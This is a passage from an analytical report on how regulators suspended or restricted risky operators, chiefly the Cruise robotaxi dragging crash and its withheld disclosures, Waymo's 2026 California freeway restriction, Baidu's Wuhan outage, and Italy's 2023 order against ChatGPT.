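The company paid a civil penalty of $5.45 million in 2005, then the largest in US nuclear industry history (Toledo Blade, *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying*, 2006). In January 2006 it agreed to pay another $28 million under a deferred prosecution agreement over what it had told the NRC. The same day, prosecutors announced charges against two former employees and a contractor for allegedly giving the NRC false statements about past inspections (Department of Justice, *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million*, 2006). Boeing later made the same kind of agreement, also over what it had told its regulator.

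### The orders that regulators do not issue

By 2004 the NRC had ordered an operating nuclear plant to shut down only once in its 28 years, after finding control-room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987. A list of such orders would leave out Davis-Besse, where the reactor was in much greater danger than anyone knew and a draft order got FirstEnergy to shut it down six weeks earlier than planned.

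The list would still be unrepresentative if it included known near-misses. Public investigations examined the draft order because workers later found a hole. The NRC also let another of the 12 reactors, D.C. Cook Unit 2 in Michigan, run 19 days past the deadline, which drew far less attention. Regulators who hold back and turn out to be right leave little record, so the known cases make hesitation look more dangerous than it usually is. Completed suspensions have the opposite bias because they include only the occasions when regulators were willing to act.

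## Cruise in California, 2023

In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet along a San Francisco street. Cruise had told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles about the crash within hours but had not mentioned the dragging. Cruise never got those permits back, and GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis 14 months after the crash.

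### Two earlier stops

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was at the wheel. Uber paused its tests at once, and eight days later Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended the company's permission to test in the state. The cars had already stopped, so his order mainly kept Uber from deciding for itself when to restart. Uber closed its Arizona program that May.

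California's DMV suspended Pony.ai's permit for driverless testing after the October 2021 crash. A diagnostic check had wrongly flagged harmless rounding errors as an error in the car's position, which shut down the driving system. The car hit the divider within 2.5 seconds, according to the California Assembly briefing. Pony.ai corrected the code immediately. By late 2022 the DMV was letting the company test again, but only with a safety driver.

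### A fleet halved by agreement

Cruise began driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022. It needed permission from two state agencies, the DMV for the cars and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) for carrying passengers. On 10 August 2023 the CPUC voted 3–1 to let Cruise and its rival Waymo sell driverless rides throughout the city at all hours. San Francisco had asked the commission to set safety requirements first (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023).

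Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency responders and stalled at intersections, and one had collided with a fire truck. The DMV could still only suspend or revoke a permit, so it negotiated with Cruise, which agreed to halve its fleet to no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night.

The agreement reduced the danger quickly and without a legal fight, but it worked only as long as the DMV could trust Cruise.

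### The crash of 2 October

At about 9:29 p.m. a Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side across Market Street on a green light. On the far side, a woman was crossing against the signal. She had passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering firm, to reconstruct the next few seconds from the car's cameras and sensors, and filed the analysis with the CPUC (Cruise, 2024). The times below are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

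| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph without braking. The Cruise car is in the next lane at 17.6 mph. |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan. |
| −0.78 | She lands face down in the Cruise car's lane. |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer right. |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | It stops for less than a tenth of a second, then moves forward again. |
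| 3.8 | Its traction control activates because her body is resisting its motion. |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds registers as a malfunction, and the car begins an immediate stop. |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest with her underneath, about 20 feet from its first stop. |

The Nissan's driver fled. The woman survived with severe injuries.

The Cruise car moved again because its software misjudged where it had hit the pedestrian. Just before the impact, its lidar (laser sensors) could detect only her raised leg, which was bent toward the next lane, so the software placed her at the side of the car and recorded a side collision. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but it was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision. It was already in that lane, but because of a map error, the software treated the spot as an unacceptable place to stop,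 and the car drove on.

While dragging the woman, the car reached 7.7 mph. Its left camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never tracked them. The car stopped only because the software mistook a mismatch in wheel speeds for a mechanical fault. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly told colleagues the next day that it was good the car had stopped after 20 feet, because the software allowed it to travel up to 100 feet or a full block while looking for a place to pull over.

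Cruise maintained that its car "unavoidably struck" the pedestrian. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided her either. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that the car had several ways to avoid the first impact but could not recognize that someone in the next lane was about to be hit.

Exponent's own figures partly support that criticism. The car could have avoided hitting the woman by braking 0.78 seconds before impact, more than two seconds after the Nissan hit her. The software had predicted paths for both the woman and the Nissan, but it did not account for how a collision between them would affect the car's own lane.

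Dragging the pedestrian is harder to excuse, because Exponent found that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on. Cruise could also have prevented this with a more cautious rule, such as requiring a car that had hit a pedestrian to stay still until remote staff confirmed that it was safe to move.

### What Cruise knew by morning

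Most of what is known about Cruise's response comes from a report dated 24 January 2024 by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and GM hired the day after the suspension. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but did not interview the regulators.

Some people working for Cruise had evidence of the drag almost immediately. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood and saw skin on the road two to three car lengths behind the car. Notes from a later internal review describe a remote operator who could "see and hear the bumps" and another who saw the car already pulling over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) concludes that the remote team seemed to know of the drag at once, while Cruise's crisis team had to work it out for itself. Quinn Emanuel could not verify the operators' accounts because one declined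 an interview and the other did not respond.

Cruise's managers spent that night countering early news reports that blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. One executive wrote that the company was "under siege". Cruise's first public statement, at 12:53 a.m., did not mention the drag because its writers did not yet know about it.

At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, wrote in an online channel with 77 employees that the car appeared to have moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. crisis meeting where this was discussed. At 6:28 a.m. staff received a 45-second, nine-camera video that showed the car dragging her. The video had been available since 2:14 a.m., but nobody had received an alert.

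Senior leaders met at 6:45 a.m. and decided not to correct the public statement. Cruise's press team continued into the afternoon to tell reporters that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately" after the impact, and to show them a clip that ended before the car dragged the pedestrian. Forbes reported the dragging on 6 October, citing a city politician.

Around midday on 3 October, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether the fleet should stop until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the data did not justify stopping. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The cars stayed on the road for three more weeks with a fault that Cruise's engineers had identified.

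### The briefings on 3 October

Cruise briefed five sets of officials that day:

| Time | Officials | The full video | The drag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | Mayor's office | Played twice, with connection problems | Not discussed |
| 10:30 a.m. | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Kept freezing or going blank | Not discussed |
| 11:30 a.m. | DMV and California Highway Patrol | Disputed | Not discussed |
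| About 12:30 p.m. | CPUC, by telephone | Not shown | Not discussed |
| 3:30 p.m. | City transport, police and fire officials | Played several times without problems | Officials noticed it and asked |

Cruise planned to play the video, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions. According to notes of a discussion among staff preparing for the NHTSA meeting, deputy general counsel Alicia Fenrick called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". The staff decided to show NHTSA the full video so that nobody could accuse them of hiding anything.

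Wood then tried to play the video from his home computer over a poor connection. At least two people at the meeting recalled that he paused it after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. The group also discussed how rescuers had freed the woman, and someone remarked that the last thing you would want to do is move the car with a pedestrian underneath. Nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved with her underneath. A Cruise lawyer told a colleague afterwards that the video had cut out before the second movement. The company sent NHTSA the complete file at 1:40 p.m.

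Fenrick and Wood were also at the DMV meeting an hour later, and again nobody mentioned the drag. The DMV later wrote that the footage it saw had ended at the car's first stop. Several Cruise employees believed the DMV had seen the whole video at least once, but one agreed with the DMV. A forensic check of Wood's computer showed he had the full video and had shared his screen for more than 20 minutes, but could not show which version he had played.

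Wood probably started the full video. When Cruise showed the DMV a different recording ten days later, an official reportedly objected that it was not the one they had seen and asked for the nine-camera view. But the DMV probably did not see the ending clearly. Right after the meeting, Wood apologized to a colleague for "bandwidth issues". City officials who watched the video without interruptions that afternoon noticed the second movement, and a Cruise employee seeing it for the first time compared it to a "jolt of lightning". Eight officials from the DMV and Highway Patrol would probably not all have missed it if the video had played properly.

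Quinn Emanuel reached a similar conclusion, but considered the dispute "beside the point" because Cruise should have told the DMV about the drag anyway. In another dispute, over the CPUC's call, Cruise's representative said he had offered to show the analyst the video and she had declined, but she stated under oath that he had made no such offer.

### How the DMV found out

A DMV spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) that the department learned of the dragging from NHTSA. On 10 October, the DMV asked Cruise for footage from all nine cameras. On 13 October, Cruise instead presented a nine-minute recording from six cameras, without the low front views that best showed the impact and second movement. The DMV officials insisted on the original video, and Cruise uploaded it that day.

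At a meeting on 16 October, a DMV official accused Cruise of misleading the department. A Highway Patrol official said the company had an "affirmative duty" to volunteer such facts. Prashanthi Raman, a Cruise vice president, spoke to the Highway Patrol official that evening and told colleagues she believed she had repaired the relationship. A week later, a political consultant told her that a suspension was coming.

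Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the drag. NHTSA requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise gave the job mainly to a paralegal who did not know about the drag, and the lawyers who reviewed his first report did not add it. In a second report, on 10 October, Cruise stated that there were no updates. It included the drag only in its third report, on 3 November, after GM had urged it to. Cruise sent the DMV no written account of the crash through the DMV's usual form, because it understood the form to apply only to cars running under a testing permit.

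Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude. Its best argument is that Cruise would have had little reason to hide the drag from the DMV while sending the full video to NHTSA on the same day. But the firm was working for Cruise and GM, and it relied heavily on employees' memories. It also heard second-hand accounts that someone at the DMV meeting said afterwards that Cruise had "dodged a bullet".

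There was probably no organized plan to deceive the DMV, but people at Cruise knew the most important fact about the crash and that the video had not played properly, and they did not inform the agency. Luu, who wrote a detailed summary of the report, argues that such behavior is normal in the technology industry and that Cruise was probably more open than most large tech companies would have been. That may explain why Cruise's staff saw little wrong with their conduct, but most tech companies do not need a safety regulator's permission to operate.

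### The two grounds for suspension

On 24 October the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits, one for deployment and one for testing. It left a third permit in force, so Cruise could still test in California with a safety driver.

The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gave two grounds for suspending the deployment permit. The first was unsafe performance, because the DMV found that the second movement had increased the risk of further injury and showed that Cruise's cars "may lack the ability" to respond safely to a crash involving a pedestrian. The second was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not disclosing the second movement on 3 October. This ground did not depend on which video Wood had played, because the DMV treated the omission itself as a misrepresentation.

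The testing permit was subject to different rules. In a companion order, the California DMV (2023) reasoned that the test cars might respond to a pedestrian in the same unsafe way, and that Cruise's silence had itself put the public at risk by making the cars' safety harder to judge. Cruise had 60 days to request a hearing on this order, and five for the one on the deployment permit.

Vogt called the DMV's director that morning to try to prevent the suspension. He recalled asking whether the DMV really wanted to suspend a permit over a "human led accident". The first collision did begin with the human-driven Nissan, and Cruise said this was the first injury to a pedestrian in more than five million miles. But one injury in that distance is too little data to estimate the true rate well, which could plausibly have been anywhere from one per 200 million miles to one per 900,000. The DMV's stronger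 evidence was the fault itself, which was in software that the whole fleet used, so another car could have made the same mistake.

The trigger interval was 22 days from the crash, or 11 days from when the DMV received the full video. The warning interval was about ten weeks, counting from the August incidents, although those involved different problems. Cruise's silence explains only part of the delay, since NHTSA had the full video on the afternoon after the crash but took 13 days to open an investigation and did not order the cars off the road.

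The CPUC quickly suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers, KQED reported. That week, Cruise paused its driverless cars in every other market without being ordered to. On 2 November it filed a recall of 950 vehicles to install new software, which it said would have kept the car still after the October impact.

The California DMV set no end date for the suspension. To get its permits back, Cruise had to explain what caused the crash and why it failed to share complete information at first, and show that it had tested its fixes.

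### The penalties

Cruise settled with three authorities over what it had told them:

- **The CPUC** could have fined it $1.5 million, and Cruise offered $75,000, as Fortune (2024) reported. They settled for $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.
- **NHTSA** fined it $1.5 million under a consent order, an agreement with binding terms, which the Products Liability Law Reporter dates to 26 September 2024. NHTSA announced it four days later (Chapman (2024), in *GM’s Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*). Cruise had to submit a plan for better reporting and meet the agency every quarter for at least two years. It had also amended four earlier crash reports to add missing details, according to the text of the order from NHTSA.
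- **The Justice Department** charged it in November 2024 with giving NHTSA a false record. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement lasting three years, according to Claims Journal (2024).

These penalties totaled about $2.1 million. They concerned what Cruise had told its regulators, not the drag itself. Boeing's 2021 agreement and FirstEnergy's 2006 agreement over Davis-Besse also concerned what the companies had told their regulators.

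The criminal case went further than Quinn Emanuel had. Cruise admitted to the charge that it gave NHTSA a false report "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" an investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The two findings are not directly comparable, because the charge concerned that written report and not the meeting with the DMV, and a company may accept such a charge to avoid a trial. But after the admission, Cruise could no longer plausibly blame a bad internet connection for its failure to inform regulators.

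### Whether concealment ended the company

Quinn Emanuel called the suspension "a proverbial self-inflicted wound", which implies that Cruise could have kept its permits by being open about the crash. Some evidence supports this. Cruise and the DMV were still discussing a larger fleet in mid-October, and a DMV official hinted on 16 October that the department wanted to resolve the crash first. Cruise also had a software fix within a month. Pony.ai corrected its fault quickly and was testing again about a year after its crash, although nobody was hurt in that crash.

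Cruise's silence also made a compromise much harder. In August the DMV had accepted a voluntary cut in the fleet because it had no power to order one. In October it could have asked Cruise to take its cars off the road until they had the new software, but it would have had to trust a company it believed had just misled it.

The DMV might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had disclosed the morning after the crash that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Unsafe performance was a sufficient ground by itself, and driving on with a person trapped underneath was an obvious example. With an honest account, the DMV might even have suspended the permits three weeks earlier. Arizona suspended Uber's tests after a death without accusing the company of hiding anything.

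The suspension did not close Cruise immediately. Vogt and other senior executives left (OPB, *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies*, 2024), and the company cut 24% of its staff in December 2023. But GM then became much more involved in running Cruise and tried to get its robotaxis back on the road, according to Fortune (2024). Cruise resumed driving with safety drivers in other states in 2024.

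GM announced on 10 December 2024 that it was giving up the robotaxi business, although the California Assembly briefing dates the announcement to October. GM cited the time and money needed to expand the business and the growing competition. It kept Cruise's technology for the driver-assistance system in its own cars.

Concealment therefore probably made the suspension longer and led to Cruise's leaders losing their jobs, but the evidence does not show that it ended the company. The crash alone could have led regulators to suspend Cruise's permits for a time, and GM had commercial reasons to stop. Those reasons are hard to separate from the effects of the concealment, because the months without driverless service left Cruise further behind Waymo, its main competitor. Waymo had won the same permission in the August 2023 vote, and by September 2025 it was providing more than a million passenger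 trips a month in California.

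## Waymo and Baidu, 2026: restrictions short of a full suspension

On 11 November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they kept driving into construction zones. Waymo could still carry passengers on ordinary streets. When Cruise's cars caused trouble in August 2023, the DMV could only take away the whole permit or ask the company to cooperate. Rules approved on 28 April 2026 gave the DMV options between those two.

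### California's new rules

Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the department can reduce the number of cars in an area, limit the places, road types or weather in which they drive, shorten their operating hours, or require a person on board. The list is open-ended, and the department's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), also includes limits on speed.

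Restrictions follow the same procedure as suspensions, with 30 days' notice unless the DMV has grounds to act immediately, such as an "imminent hazard". That phrase replaced an older ground for immediate suspension, that a company's cars were "not safe for the public's operation". The new test looks harder to meet, because a car can be unsafe without being about to hurt anyone, but it still leaves much to the DMV's judgment. The law firm Covington notes that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk", one of the grounds for orders that require notice.

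To have a restriction lifted, a company submits data on how it has dealt with the problem, and the DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied. The rules set no deadline and no minimum amount of testing. By contrast, a company that wants to add a new type of road to its permit must update its safety case and drive at least 25,000 test miles. A company could therefore need less evidence to return to freeways after a dangerous fault than to start using them, unless the DMV asked for more.

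Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue notices of noncompliance for driverless cars' traffic violations. The company must forward each notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 in urgent cases. An officer who sees a violation but does not stop the car must send the notice to both the company and the DMV within 72 hours. After a traffic stop, only the company has to inform the DMV, and according to the California Assembly briefing, police have no clear way to check that it did. A notice carries no set penalty, whereas human drivers pay fines and can eventually lose their licences.

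The rules also changed what companies report. They used to report every "disengagement" of a test car, meaning that the driving software had failed or a safety driver had to take over. They must now report failures that keep the system from driving reliably. The California DMV said this would avoid large numbers of reports about routine deactivations. Besides crash reports, companies with deployment permits must file quarterly reports on stalled cars, stating how long each car stood in traffic, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether other cars in the fleet stalled at the same time.

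A car that drives through a row of cones without hitting anything or stalling might not appear in any of these reports. The DMV can still demand information about a particular incident, including video, the software version and any similar cases. A credible social media post is enough to justify such a demand. If the permit holder fails to answer or gives a misleading answer, the DMV can restrict or suspend the permit.

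### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began offering some passengers freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix on 12 November 2025. No other company in the United States had offered driverless rides on highways, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). Over the next year, its cars drove into freeway construction zones in three clusters of incidents. Waymo described the first two in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the DMV described the third.

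| Date in 2026 | Place | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Phoenix | In six events, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes | Waymo paused freeway driving and recalled its software |
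| 5 November | US 101 near Burlingame | Three cars entered an active closure | The DMV barred Waymo from freeways |

In the May cluster, some cars failed to recognize the construction zone or gave more weight to avoiding other hazards. One passenger posted on 19 May that his Waymo had "blasted through cones", swerved around trucks and sped away from the police. SFist (2026) reported that his second video showed a remote Waymo operator taking over the car beforehand. Waymo replied that its cars safely passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day.

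That average is a poor guide to the risk of incursions at a particular site. All the cars run the same software, so a road layout that confuses one is likely to confuse the next. Seven cars made incursions on one day in May. A construction crew working behind cones arranged in a way that confuses the software would face a risk far higher than one in many thousands.

Waymo's safety committee stopped freeway driving on 19 May, the day after the incursions, and the company publicly confirmed the pause that Thursday, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Its sixth recall, in June, covered 3,871 vehicles, all the cars that could drive on freeways without a human.

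The new software was better at recognizing construction zones, gave them higher priority over other hazards and slowed the car if it might already be inside one. It also improved the car's response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a construction zone, and improved its methods for identifying planned closures. According to the filing, Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June and made the last software update on 29 June. Passengers apparently had to wait longer, because Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return on 29 July.

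The May stop was probably a voluntary pause, though it is unclear whether the DMV ordered any of the restrictions. The recall filing attributes the decision to Waymo's own committee, and Waymo said in June that it had "voluntarily restricted" freeway driving and notified state and federal regulators, as The American Bazaar (2026) reported. The California Assembly briefing, written three weeks after the incursions, listed no DMV action against Waymo. However, the DMV had gained the power to order such a stop three weeks before the incursions, and in November it referred to a "prior restriction" after the May incidents, which sounds like an order.

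### The November order

On 5 November three Waymo cars entered the closure on US 101. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). A video that spread widely online shows an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

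The DMV restricted Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits on 11 November. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told KQED that Waymo's freeway driving was an imminent hazard because of "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". He said the incident with the Highway Patrol had also contributed to the decision (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, 2026).

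Waymo responded that the encounters on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It did not publicly dispute the DMV's power to act, and said it was working with state officials "diligently and responsibly" to resume freeway driving. According to Potter, it called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That description is hard to accept after three clusters in seven months, two of them after Waymo had tried to fix the problem.

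The trigger interval was six days, compared with 22 for Cruise. The DMV had less to investigate this time, because it already knew about the May incursions and nobody has accused Waymo of hiding the new ones. The warning interval was almost six months counting from the Bay Area incursions, or seven counting from the first one in Phoenix.

The public learned of the order only on 17 November, when the San Francisco Business Times reported it. California's rules require a restricted company to notify the owners of the affected cars, but Waymo owns all of its cars, so the requirement did not inform passengers. Passengers needed a warning less once the cars were off the freeway, but the delay kept other states and cities from learning promptly that California considered the same software dangerous.

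Waymo said on 17 November that it had also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. It had been offering them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Its statement didn't say when the wider pause began. If Waymo waited until the order became public, it carried passengers on freeways in three other states for up to six more days after California had judged its cars too dangerous for freeways there.

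To return its robotaxis to California freeways, Waymo must show that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within the conditions they were designed for, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV gave no timeline for its review. Waymo can still test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, which lets it collect this evidence. The restriction was apparently still in force in early December 2026.

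### A narrow order and its limits

The order did not affect most of Waymo's business. The company said it was still providing more than half a million trips a week on surface streets across its markets. Some passengers in California would have longer journeys, but few would lose the service entirely. A full suspension would have removed a service that may be safer than human drivers. Waymo claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, although an average over all its driving is weak evidence about the danger to a road crew on a freeway.

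A freeway restriction suits the construction-zone fault because the danger comes largely from speed. The DMV also wants proof that Waymo's cars respond properly to emergency vehicles, but the restriction suits that problem less well because the cars meet emergency vehicles on city streets too. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) lists a Waymo that drove past police cars at a crime scene in Atlanta in February and another that blocked ambulances during a shooting in Austin in March. If the car on Interstate 280 misread the police because of a general weakness, the order removed the danger only at freeway speeds and left it in place on city streets.

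The DMV may have had good reasons to stop there. One car's attempt to pass a traffic break is weak evidence of a fault that affects driving on all roads, and the department can tighten the restriction if more evidence appears. Under the old rules, it would have had to decide immediately whether the incident justified shutting down the whole service.

### How far to trust an operator's fix

Waymo's behavior in May gave the DMV good reasons to trust it. Waymo stopped its freeway rides within a day, and a DMV order could hardly have stopped them sooner. The company also told its regulators and filed a recall, and nobody was hurt. Cruise, by contrast, had kept its cars on the road for three weeks after its engineers identified the fault that made one of them drag a pedestrian.

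But an order would have changed who decided when they resumed. That happened in 2018, when Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests after Uber had already stopped them. The DMV could have imposed a restriction on Waymo in May, and while the recall was open it had a separate ground for immediate action against the affected cars. If it did neither, Waymo could return as soon as its safety staff were satisfied.

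The federal recall was a weak check on the fix. Waymo said its cars tended to enter construction zones because the software misjudged priorities "and/or" failed to recognize the zone. That description did not identify which fault had caused each incursion. The amended filing shows that every car had the remedy and describes the software changes, but it contains no test results showing how often the remedy worked.

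The time on the road after the fix was also weak evidence that it had worked. Waymo had offered freeway rides for 150 days before the first incursion listed in the recall filing, so a few months without an incursion was normal even with the fault present. By the end of the May cluster, the filing listed incursions on three days out of 187, or about one day every two months. About 99 days passed between the reported return in late July and the incursions on 5 November. If the fix had achieved nothing, the old rate would have produced about 1.6 days with incursions in that period, and the chance of at most one such day would have been about half.

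This calculation is rough because Waymo's freeway driving did not stay constant and its filing mentioned "other events" without describing them. The fix may have helped a great deal, or even cured the original fault, with a different fault causing the November incursions. The three known clusters may not share a cause, since the Phoenix cars missed signs at closed ramps while the Bay Area cars passed between cones from an open lane. But ordinary driving could not have shown by November whether the fix worked.

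Regulators could get better evidence from tests that recreate the problem. Waymo could drive its cars through many staged closures with different signs, cones, lighting and traffic, with a specialist ready to brake. It could also run the new software on sensor recordings from each earlier incursion and show the DMV whether the car would still have entered. The most useful tests would include layouts that engineers had not used when writing the fix, since software can handle the cases its designers considered and still fail on others. The FAA similarly had airline crews and its own pilots test the changes to the 737 MAX before it lifted the grounding.

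Such tests take time, and requiring too many could keep a safe service off the road for months. After a first failure with no injuries, accepting the company's fix may be a reasonable risk if the regulator can stop the service quickly if the fix fails, as the DMV did in November. But construction workers were exposed to that risk without agreeing to it. After a second failure, the company's confidence is much weaker evidence, because it was just as confident before that failure.

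### The Wuhan outage and China's licence halt

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis stopped at the same time in Wuhan, China. They belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the internet company Baidu, China's largest robotaxi provider. Some stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours. Others stranded passengers in fast-moving traffic, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026).

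Most of what is known about the government's response comes from a Bloomberg article of 29 April that relied on unnamed sources. Bloomberg reported that local authorities had suspended Apollo Go's service in Wuhan while they investigated. It also reported that China had stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles nationwide, so companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new pilot projects or expand to more cities.

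Reuters could not immediately verify Bloomberg's report of the suspension, and three ministries and Baidu did not respond to its questions (Parashuraman, 2026, *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*). Semafor and Fortune soon described the suspension as a fact, but Fortune cited Bloomberg for the details and Semafor named no other source, so neither article is independent confirmation.

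Some other evidence fits the account. Reuters reported that earlier in April authorities had told local governments to carry out inspections and supervise road tests more strictly. Two of Baidu's rivals, Pony.ai and WeRide, said their existing services were running normally, which is consistent with a halt on new licences only. Pony.ai also said its preparations in Changsha and Hangzhou were going as planned. That is harder to reconcile with a ban on expansion, though a company can prepare for a launch before it has permission.

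If Bloomberg was right, the national halt came within 29 days of the outage. Unlike every other measure described so far, it took no running car off the road. It kept the industry from growing while officials investigated, and it applied even to companies whose cars had not failed. Baidu's shares fell 3.9% that day, and its rivals' shares fell by less.

Officials had some reason to include Baidu's rivals in the freeze on new licences. If they did not yet know why 100 cars had stopped at once, they could not rule out the same weakness in other fleets, and each new licence would have put more cars at risk. A freeze is also much less disruptive than suspending every robotaxi in the country. But Pony.ai's and WeRide's existing cars could still strand passengers if they had the same weakness. If they did not, the freeze penalised both companies for Baidu's failure and gave them less reason to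 build more reliable systems, since they would be restricted either way.

Reuters's summary of Bloomberg's account gave no end date for the halt and no conditions for lifting it. It is unclear whether China has since resumed issuing licences, so the return interval is unknown for both the national halt and the suspension in Wuhan. Companies cannot plan a fleet without knowing what they must prove or to whom.

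### San Francisco's power cut

Waymo's cars had caused a similar problem three months before the Wuhan outage. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic signals across San Francisco, and cars from Waymo's fleet of 800 to 1,000 began stopping in the streets. According to the California Assembly briefing, they stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive and demanded that the company clear its cars from the streets.

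Semafor judged the San Francisco outage less dramatic than Wuhan's, and the cars eventually finished their trips and returned to their depots. A power cut that disabled traffic signals caused the San Francisco stoppage, whereas Semafor attributed Wuhan's to a failure of Baidu's system. But the cars in San Francisco blocked roads and emergency vehicles when the city's responders were already busy. At a hearing on 2 March 2026, the head of the city's emergency management department, Mary Ellen Carroll, complained that responders were becoming "default roadside assistance" for robotaxis.

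The DMV apparently took no formal action against Waymo. Under the old rules, it would have had to suspend the whole service, which would have been hard to justify over a rare citywide blackout, especially once the cars were moving again. Waymo updated its software to handle dark signals better. According to a letter by Huneycutt (2026), a CPUC official, Waymo also later told the commission how it keeps riders safe during operational disruptions, as part of a request related to expanding its service.

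Under the April rules, the DMV could have limited the number of Waymo's cars in San Francisco until the company showed that its cars could cope with a blackout. A smaller fleet would have meant fewer cars blocking the streets and fewer requests to Waymo's remote staff. This limit would have fit the danger better than China's reported freeze, because it would have reduced the number of cars already on the road without restricting other companies.

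Since July 2026, the new rules have also required companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, through staff who know the car's situation. The legislature had required a dedicated emergency line in a 2024 law, but the DMV's standard for it took effect six months after the blackout. Emergency officials can now declare an area off limits, and a company must tell its cars to leave within two minutes. That would keep more cars from arriving, but a car stalled because it cannot interpret a dark intersection may be unable to leave, and someone would still have to move it.

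## National blocks on chatbots, 2023 to 2026

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, so OpenAI cut off Italian users of its chatbot, ChatGPT. ChatGPT had no permit to suspend, so the Garante relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. In 2025 Italy and South Korea used privacy law against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and in January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia used communications law against Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. None of these laws was designed for AI safety, which limited what the authorities could ask for.

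### Italy's order against ChatGPT

The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), its later decision to fine OpenAI, gives the fullest official account of the case. On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It could also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers, including 440 in Italy. OpenAI fixed the bug the same day. On 23 March it told the Irish data protection authority, because it was setting up a subsidiary in Ireland and assumed that authority would inform its counterparts, but the Garante learned of the breach from the press.

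Besides the breach, the Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training its models on that data, and did not check users' ages, although the service was meant for people over 13. According to Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA*, the Garante had also tested ChatGPT and found that some of its statements about people were false.

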